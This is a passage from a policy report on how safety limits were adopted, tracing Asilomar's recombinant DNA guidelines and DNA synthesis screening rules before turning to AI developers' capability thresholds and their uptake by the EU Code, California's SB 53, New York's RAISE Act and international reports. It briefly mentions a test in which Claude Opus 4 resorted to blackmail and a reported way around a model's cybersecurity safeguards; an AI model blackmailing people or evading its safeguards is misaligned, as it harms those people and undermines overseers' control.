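The guidelines spread in Europe through the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a scientists' body that worked closely with NIH, and Europe influenced them in turn. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that when NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, it included most of the recommendations from a meeting at Ascot, England, and that EMBO's advisers endorsed the new version the same month. The revision also suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

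Better knowledge of the risks was one reason the rules were relaxed. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH later exempted some kinds of experiment and left more decisions to local bodies, while extending the guidelines to gene therapy and the release of modified organisms. But EMBO and NIH had also coordinated their efforts to relax the rules, and many of the scientists involved wanted to get on with their work, so it is hard to tell how much the better knowledge mattered.

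Asilomar's scheme resembles a series of capability thresholds more than a red line. It called for stronger safeguards as estimated risk rose and put only some experiments off limits. That made the scheme easy to loosen without abandoning it, and the NIH guidelines are still in use half a century later.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA build it to the sequence a customer sends them. In 2002 scientists made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have a short fragment of the smallpox virus's genome delivered to a house in London. Many suppliers then screened their orders only sometimes or not at all.

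The main account of what followed is *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to reduce misuse and partly to head off clumsy laws like one Congress had passed in 2004. That law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

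In 2009 a group of German companies wanted human experts to review suspicious gene synthesis orders, while two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. Omitting human review would have made screening faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the idea. On 19 November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a Harmonized Screening Protocol very similar to the German code. Members would screen sequences and customers, have experts review possible matches, keep records, and refuse and report suspect orders.

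The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own draft guidance eight days later and a final version in October 2010. Officials had been working on the subject since 2007, so they did not simply copy the protocol, though HHS said it had developed the guidance in the context of existing industry protocols. Some later accounts reverse the order. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, for example, presents the protocol as practical detail added to the 2010 guidance. Most likely, the protocol and the guidance both recorded what careful companies already did.

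Like the protocol, the HHS guidance called for checking the customer, checking the sequence and following up on anything suspicious. HHS added a list of warning signs about customers and advice on when to call the FBI. Compliance remained voluntary. Some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted.

Later borrowing is easier to trace. In 2017 the consortium limited sales of DNA from regulated pathogens to "bona fide" laboratories, and HHS adopted the term in 2023. The consortium and HHS both initially called for records to be kept for eight years. HHS then reduced its minimum to three, but the policy of November 2026 returned to eight, which the consortium had kept throughout. California borrowed most directly, in a 2022 law that instructs its state universities to consider the consortium's criteria when they buy synthetic DNA.

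### The number that changed from 200 to 50

The most precise limit in these documents is the minimum length of DNA that a supplier must check. It is measured in base pairs, or in nucleotides for single-stranded DNA.

| Date | Document | Force | What suppliers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Consortium's protocol | Members' promise | The complete sequence of every gene order |
| November 2009 | HHS draft guidance | Voluntary | Double-stranded orders of 200 or more |
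| October 2010 | HHS final guidance | Voluntary | All double-stranded orders, for dangerous stretches of 200 |
| 2017 | Consortium's version 2 | Members' promise | Stretches of 200 |
| October 2023 | HHS revised guidance | Voluntary | DNA and RNA of 50 or more |
| 2024 | Federal framework | Condition of federal funding | Stretches of 200, then 50 from October 2026 |
| November 2026 | National policy | Condition of federal funding, with penalties | Orders of 50 or more |

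The companies seem to have supplied much of the screening procedure, but the figure of 200 probably came from the government. It appears in the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), whereas the IGSC consortium promised to screen complete sequences in its founding announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

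The 200-base-pair figure had a practical basis. *Why Screen Sequences 200 bp at a Time?*, from the research organisation Battelle, explains that genes are usually at least that long and that checking shorter stretches produces more false alarms for staff to investigate. But when commenters called the figure arbitrary, HHS agreed. It stopped using 200 base pairs as the minimum size of an order and kept it as the length of the stretch that a company must be able to detect inside a longer sequence.

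Scientists at a meeting in January 2010 had already asked HHS to drop the cutoff. By 2020, most respondents to a government consultation wanted a figure of 40 to 50. The gene therapy society ASGCT wrote in its *Screening Framework for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* that lowering it to 50 would add little burden for suppliers, because computers and algorithms had improved. HHS recommended 50 in October 2023, almost 14 years after that first meeting, when the change had become easier to make.

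### From advice to a condition of funding

Concern about AI helped turn the advice on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA into a requirement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk and told agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. The resulting framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance. Suppliers were first to check sequences in 200-nucleotide windows and later in 50-nucleotide windows, a change the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates to 13 October 2026.

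The framework did not last in its original form until that date. The funding condition took effect on 26 April 2025, and nine days later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The consortium had updated its protocol to fit the original framework in September 2024, so companies that followed the government's lead waited more than two years for the new requirements.

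The new policy is stricter than the old one. Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will test both the software and the suppliers. Laboratory machines that make DNA must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

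*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes the bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would have the money to do its part. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall noted that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in laboratories.

The British government issued guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American version but asks suppliers to have customers update their details every 18 months. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a stronger measure, the Biotech Act, which would legally require suppliers to screen orders and check customers, whoever funds them. The EU was still considering it in June 2026, when Epstein and colleagues published their history. If it passes, the EU will have gone straight to a legal duty, while the United States,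 which wrote the first national guidance, still relies on grant conditions.

### Firms outside the consortium

The consortium's five founders estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity (Bionity, 2009). Someone planning an attack needs only one supplier that does not screen, so the share of companies that screen is more informative than their share of capacity. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set a goal of having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

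Practices varied among firms outside the consortium. The German companies had their own serious code, and a 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found widespread voluntary compliance with the HHS guidance. But nothing stopped a supplier from skipping screening and charging less, and the preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with firms that do this. Consortium membership did not guarantee much either. To join, a company had to show that it could screen, but it never had to pass another test, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

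This helps explain why large manufacturers came to ask for regulation. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, and bills are pending in both houses of Congress. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter in which scientists, security experts and former officials called for mandatory screening. The letter's supporters included the heads of leading AI companies and critics of AI.

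### What favoured adoption

A shared definition helped in both cases. Screeners could start with pathogens that governments already regulated, so nobody had to agree on a new list. AI developers' biological thresholds use different baselines, so they offer no such common starting point. Progress was slowest on sequences that the shared definition didn't cover. In 2010 HHS declined to say which sequences from unregulated organisms were dangerous, because there was no objective way to decide. HHS broadened the definition in 2023, after many commenters had called the draft wording ambiguous. The 2024 framework then narrowed it to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Under the 2026 policy, NIST will maintain the official list.

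Someone also had to make the limit a condition of funding or a legal requirement. NIH, which controlled the grants, did this almost immediately. The government could have done the same for DNA synthesis, and a federal advisory board recommended it in December 2006. But the government chose voluntary guidance because it was easier to update and needed no new regulator. The first funding condition took effect more than 18 years after the board's recommendation. An official body with the power to act is evidently not enough, and in this case fears about AI seem to have prompted the government to use that power.

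Outsiders could also check the evidence without relying on the good faith of the people under scrutiny. Laboratories could test whether modified microbes were as dangerous as people feared, and publish the results. NIST compared several screening tools on a standard set of sequences in 2025, and the *Guardian* reporter had shown much earlier that anybody could test a supplier by placing an order.

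Finally, adoption cost the leading firms little because they already screened. A legal requirement would mainly impose new costs on their cheaper rivals. The American Enterprise Institute uses this as a selling point in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, arguing that the law should codify what responsible companies already do. Cost was an obstacle at first, because expert review stayed expensive while the price of DNA fell, but free screening software has since made it less of one.

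These conditions come from two cases in one field, both of which ended in adoption, so they are best treated as things that helped. The difference in speed between the two cases is more informative. Screening had willing companies and a usable definition by 2010, but for the next 14 years it lacked a government decision to make it compulsory.

### What the authors of the limits left out

Critics argue that people who set their own limits leave out the questions they would rather not face. Asilomar's participants discussed how recombinant DNA research should proceed but did not ask whether it should. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many people feared that the research was a step towards redesigning human beings, and no level of laboratory containment could address that fear.

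NIH heard similar objections at a public hearing on its guidelines in 1976. The scientist Roy Curtiss warned that researchers who worked with recombinant DNA might appear to have a vested interest in the rules, and suggested consulting a broader group. Other speakers objected that privately funded research would be exempt or that the public had too little say. NIH still issued guidelines that broadly followed the experts' recommendations, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. *Pathogen Security* counts it as an advantage that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first, but a critic would object to that.

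Screening raises a milder version of the same concern. A 2007 study by the Venter Institute and others set out options for controlling DNA suppliers, owners of DNA-making machines, and the scientists who use the DNA. The 2010 guidance covered only suppliers of double-stranded DNA. HHS left out makers of shorter, single-stranded pieces, partly because screening would have been much harder for them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the remaining risks. Gronvall says there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering any, and would like more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

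The history of DNA synthesis screening suggests that a narrow first limit delays broader ones more than it prevents them. The scientists who met in January 2010 criticised both the 200-base-pair cutoff and the reliance on lists of regulated pathogens. The 2023 guidance largely addressed both complaints and also covered machine makers and research institutions. The gap in coverage of privately funded research has lasted longer. Speakers at the NIH hearing complained about it in 1976, and a privately funded American laboratory can still legally buy DNA from a supplier that does not meet the new federal standard.

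## Have laws and regulators adopted the developers' lines?

No law in California, New York or the European Union has copied a developer's danger threshold. California requires the largest AI developers to set their own thresholds, New York will do the same from January 2027, and the EU has a voluntary code with a similar rule. The 2025 determinations reached lawmakers in California, where a report written for the governor cited Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 as evidence of growing danger.

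### Three kinds of uptake

Lawmakers can use a developer's work in three ways. They can copy its threshold into a law that applies to every company. They can require each developer to set a threshold and follow it, without deciding whether the threshold is a good one. Or they can cite a determination as a reason to pass a rule that has little to do with the threshold.

Suppose one company promises safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chances of making a weapon, while another promises them only for a tenfold increase. Each builds a model that triples those chances. If the law copies the first company's threshold, both need safeguards. If the law only makes companies keep their own promises, the first company must add safeguards and the second can release its model without any. The more careful company also takes a greater legal risk, because its stricter promise is easier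 to break.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 offers a voluntary way to comply, as the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain in *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to turning frontier safety frameworks into a regulatory system.

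A company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers for each main risk, based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier calls for. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. But the company chooses where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, as the Georgetown research centre CSET points out.

The Code leaves the line itself to the developer but adopts much of the reasoning behind a precautionary determination. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. Inconclusive tests would therefore be a poor justification for releasing a model without safeguards. This resembles Anthropic's 2025 rule that staff had to show a model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's framework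 had no such rule when the company cleared o3.

Signatories also have to show the EU's AI Office far more than they show the public. They send it their unredacted framework and, before a release, a report that justifies accepting the risks. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Outsiders had no comparable material for checking Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.

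CSET considers it critical that companies fix their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. Under the Code, a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but the Code also calls for updates as appropriate and sets no clear waiting period for them, so a company might still be able to change its criteria shortly before a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The Code might have allowed that, provided that Anthropic explained the change in a changelog and gave the AI Office the new version within five business days.

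The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No publicly known case has yet tested whether the office would reject a developer's tiers as too lax.

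### Comparing a model with one already assessed

One provision of the Code works somewhat like precedent, in that an earlier decision about one model reduces the work needed for the next. A signatory can argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. It has to justify in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the Code's criteria. If they do, the signatory does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the new model to monitor that risk after release.

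This kind of precedent only makes it easier to clear models. A developer could try to build on a clearance like o3's, but a designation like Claude Opus 4's would not oblige anyone else to act. The Code has no matching presumption that a model is dangerous because it resembles one a developer has already designated. Signatories must consider information about similar models when they identify risks, but they can still reach a different conclusion.

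A second comparison exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the baseline changes as new models are released, so one careless open-weight release can reduce the security duties of every other signatory.

The Code could still give the 2025 determinations some force indirectly, because it requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art". If the leading developers all apply safeguards to models that they cannot show are below a capability threshold, the AI Office could argue that a framework without such a rule falls short. The developers' practice would then become a legal minimum even if no regulator copied their thresholds. But if developers relaxed that practice, the state of the art could fall too, and the minimum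 with it.

### California's definition

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

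The law has its own definition of "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the text. The part about weapons differs from the developers' thresholds in almost every respect:

| | SB 53: catastrophic risk | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A foreseeable and material risk of harm | An ability | An ability |
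| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No figure | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
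| Baseline | Leaves out information that is publicly available in similar form from sources other than AI models of this kind | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 |

California's figures for harm are far lower than OpenAI's, so the law covers disasters that OpenAI's framework would not count as severe. The law's wording about help is harder to compare, because "expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the advice, while the developers' thresholds describe how much the advice helps the person who receives it. A model could give a novice expert advice that the novice lacks the laboratory skill to use, or help a novice a good deal with advice that any biology graduate could have given.

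The baseline is closest to Google DeepMind's, which also leaves out generative AI, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

SB 53 also covers models that evade human control or carry out cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful supervision. From 2027, a state department must recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

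### A duty to keep one's own promises

A large developer in California must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets its thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes the developer's promises legally binding but sets no minimum for what they must contain. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

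Earlier drafts would have required more of developers. In July, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill's author agreed that developers should notify the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain of their thresholds. This would have given California an official record of determinations, including any that a company disclosed only deep in a system card. The enacted law does not require this notice. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

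Without audits, it may be hard to tell whether a company keeps its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should make a dishonest determination riskier than it was in May 2025. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a determination based on ambiguous tests will often qualify.

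The case for this light approach is that nobody yet knows how to measure "significant" help well enough to put a figure in a statute, and that lawmakers can learn from published thresholds and results. Neither reason justifies leaving out independent checks.

### How the determinations reached California's lawmakers

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared on 17 June 2025, less than four weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. According to the report, evidence that AI models add to CBRN risks from novices had grown since the March draft. It cites Anthropic's new safeguards, Google's early-warning alert about Gemini 2.5 Pro and cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

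This is the clearest example of lawmakers' advisers using a determination as a reason to act, but they misdescribed it. They wrote that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", when in fact Anthropic could not rule out that they *were* needed. The mistake did no obvious harm, but it shows how easily people can get a double negative wrong when they cite it.

None of the three companies had found that a model was over its main threshold, so the evidence was weaker than a reader of the report might think. It was probably strong enough to justify requiring large companies to publish a framework, because that is a small burden for them, but it would not have justified a ban.

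A month later, the Assembly committee quoted the Google and OpenAI statements from the report to argue that the bill should require developers to disclose their thresholds. It reasoned that outside experts could then test models against those thresholds and check the companies' claims. That was optimistic, because companies keep much of the evidence confidential. The committee also cited the Claude Opus 4 system card, but for an experiment in which the model resorted to blackmail, not for the decision to activate ASL-3. In the final law, the legislature's findings mention the report's account of advancing capabilities as a concern the law addresses.

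The determinations therefore had a traceable but probably modest influence on SB 53. SB 1047 would already have required safety protocols in 2024, before any developer had made such a determination.

### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows one state copying another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

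The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, including the figure of 50 people and the phrase "expert-level assistance". The main differences are in the details and the enforcement:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
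| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" thresholds and safeguards | "In detail", how the developer "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

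Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that the two laws require identical. They cover the same subjects, but New York's demand for detail could make it harder for a developer to publish a vague threshold. New York can also penalize a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The original version of the act allowed far larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

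The new office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York may therefore be able to make the duties more specific without passing another law, though it is too early to know whether the office will try to address where thresholds should lie.

California and a second large state now share a definition of catastrophic harm, based on California's wording, while the developers have not agreed on a definition in biology. This matters for red lines because Schelling's argument about focal points suggests that a third legislature is more likely to copy the states' definition than to choose among the companies' versions.

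### Why developers publish two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish a legal compliance document alongside their older safety policy. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as part of how it meets the new requirements to publish a framework. OpenAI's document is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

Separating the two makes sense because a company may want to announce ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. If every published goal were enforceable, companies would publish fewer of them. Anthropic made a similar choice with its nonbinding roadmap of safety goals.

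But the separation also lets a company choose which of its promises are legally enforceable. It could keep a demanding threshold in its voluntary policy and put a vaguer one in the compliance document. Outsiders therefore need to check which document contains a threshold before they treat it as binding. However, SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that definition arguably covers the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework too, whatever the companies call them.

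### Did Anthropic's policy inform these laws?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, had "helped to inform the development of early AI policy". It named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code as examples of governments beginning to require frameworks.

The legislative records support this limited claim. SB 53's findings describe frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, and conclude that mandatory reporting is necessary because not all developers report enough. New York's law contains nearly the same sentence. Neither mentions Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, so the credit belongs to the industry's practice as a whole.

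California's legislators demonstrably took one number from Anthropic. In July 2025 they agreed to exempt companies with revenues below $100 million, a figure the committee attributed to Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules. By September they had raised it to $500 million. The number determined which companies the law covered and was unrelated to how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic also publicly supported the bill, so its influence came partly from lobbying and partly from its example.

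The evidence that the EU's Code adopted the developers' lines is mostly its close resemblance to their frontier safety frameworks. Like them, it has tiers based on capabilities, with safeguards attached to each. This doesn't amount to adopting CBRN-3 or any other particular threshold.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

In one case, the US government went further than any of these laws by forcing a developer to withdraw models it had already released. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers,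 while older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Anthropic announced the order the same day, and a US official confirmed it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

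Anthropic's determinations do not seem to have prompted the government's action. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. If that account is right, the government acted because a safeguard might have failed in a field that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not treat as a major category, and the company's biological designations played no part.

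That account comes from the restricted company, and the government has not published its own. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department can do this when it finds that an activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had just given Claude Mythos 5 the CB-1 designation as a precaution. An official could have used that designation to support such a finding, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

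Developers have reason to worry that admitting doubt about a model's safety could lead the government to shut the model down. That risk would give them an incentive to sound more certain that the model is safe. A government that wants candid determinations would need to say publicly how it will use them.

The directive is also a poor reference point because other developers cannot read it, learn which weakness prompted it or find out what Anthropic did to satisfy the department. Just Security argues that the government may have to keep relying on such one-off private orders unless it considers broader safety rules. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 left out a good deal, but it came with a public threshold, test results and an explanation.

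## Have international assessments and red-line proposals used the determinations?

International assessments have cited the 2025 determinations, but mainly as examples of cautious company practice. The best-known red-line proposals have not used the determinations to decide where to draw a line. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits based on a measure that involves no weapon or attacker.

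### The International AI Safety Report

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), said that developers had strengthened their safeguards "as a precautionary measure". It accurately described the decisions on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, including the doubt behind them. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it mentioned only the early warning and left out Google DeepMind's doubt about the critical level itself.

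The update mostly kept developers' determinations separate from the evidence about what models can do. To assess biological risk, Bengio and colleagues relied on test results, some of them from the companies' own documents, and marked company publications with an asterisk. They concluded that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested". They were right to keep determinations separate, because a determination rests largely on test results, and counting both as evidence of danger would count much of the same evidence twice. A determination can add evidence when it draws on results the developer has not published.

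Later publications shortened the account and lost some of the detail:

| Publication | What developers could not rule out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), November | That models "could be misused to help create biological weapons" | Novices and the amount of help |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), February | That models "could assist novices in developing biological weapons" | The amount of help |
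| Press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* | That systems "could meaningfully help novices" develop them | The baseline |

All three versions preserve the doubt, which California's expert report had garbled. But the amount of help matters just as much. Even a biology textbook could help a novice a little, so a developer can hardly ever rule out all assistance. A diplomat who read only the 2026 edition would learn that several companies were worried, but not how much help a model would have had to give to cross their thresholds.

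The 2026 edition lists the decisions under "A year of change", next to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The sentence that mentions them is about the safeguards developers added, but its placement could easily lead a reader to take the decisions as a sign of rising capability.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes that the report makes no policy recommendations. The report therefore could not have endorsed a threshold in any case. For a negotiator, the summary's more important finding is that outsiders have difficulty verifying whether companies follow their frameworks.

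### The UK AI Security Institute and the United Nations

The UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, also tests models. When it tested ChatGPT agent, it looked for ways around the safeguards and left the High classification to OpenAI. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute used its own tests of many systems to describe how models had improved at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. These results are evidence of capability from a body that does not sell the models, but the institute presented them as an industry-wide trend, which does not establish whether a particular model has crossed a company's threshold.

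The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025, a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked the panel for an annual summary that informs policy without prescribing it, so the panel can describe the determinations but cannot recommend that governments adopt one as a limit. The General Assembly also restricted both bodies to non-military matters, which a member state could cite to keep weapons off the agenda, although a novice misusing a commercial chatbot to build one is arguably a civilian problem.

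### Lines on help and lines on ability

Scientists from China and Western countries issued the best-known list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The list could not have used the developers' determinations, because the first of those came more than a year later. The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, building on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. Those commitments could include the developers' thresholds, but the Call's examples of red lines are worded quite differently from them.

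| | Weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | No AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm |
| Examples from the Global Call | No deployment of systems that facilitate the development of such weapons | No uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure |
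| Developers' thresholds | Significant or meaningful help to people with basic training (CBRN-3 and High) | Working attacks, without human help, on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems (one route to OpenAI's Critical) |

The Beijing red line on weapons is wider than CBRN-3 or High because it covers any "actors", so help to a state laboratory would count as well as help to a novice. However, it specifies no baseline, and "substantially" is as vague as "significantly".

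The larger difference is that the Beijing weapons line limits the help people get from a system, while the hacking line limits what the system is able to do. If a model's safeguards reliably block dangerous questions, its users gain no help with weapons, and the developer has arguably respected the weapons line. But attacks like those GPT-6 Astra carried out in OpenAI's laboratory could plausibly cause serious losses if aimed at the public. Read literally, the hacking line would therefore probably forbid Astra, however well its safeguards worked.

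The developers' biological thresholds measure how much a model helps someone, but they apply to the model with its safeguards off. A negotiator who copied "significantly help a novice" into a treaty would have to specify whether inspectors test the model with its safeguards on or off. Claude Opus 4 would have complied under the first reading as long as its classifiers worked, but its compliance would have been uncertain from the start under the second. The two readings are nearly the same for open-weight models, because users can remove most of the safeguards.

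Whether a red line limits a system's ability or the help it gives also determines what "we cannot rule it out" would mean in law. The Beijing scientists wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. If a line limits ability, a developer that cannot rule out the danger has not shown this, and its precautionary determination amounts to admitting a violation. The developer could still use evidence about its safeguards to show compliance with a line that limits help.

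### What a negotiator would still need

A treaty needs a definition that no company can rewrite. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, list useful properties for such a definition, although they were writing about limits on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Enforcing the definition should slow the activity it targets. The definition should hold up when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and it should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it. "Significantly help" does badly on the last property, since Anthropic struggled to apply it to Claude Mythos Preview even with all the test results.

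Negotiators also need a way to check compliance. In 2025 the developers chose the tests, ran most of them and decided which results to publish. An inspector would need access to the model without its safeguards, the right to choose the tests and enough time before release to run them.

The parties must then agree on the consequences. After the 2025 determinations, each developer applied safeguards that it had designed itself. If a developer cannot show that its model is below the line without safeguards, a treaty could instead bar release until an inspector confirms that the safeguards block a stated share of dangerous requests. The determinations would help in drafting such a clause because they show which tests tend to be inconclusive and how much work strong safeguards take, but the parties would still have to choose the inspector and set the required share.

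### A limit based on prediction

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that competition drives progress but humanity must keep control of its future. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes their plan's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and passing each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards.

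The second principle has the same structure as a frontier safety framework but proposes a very different measure: perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models (Pachocki, 2026).

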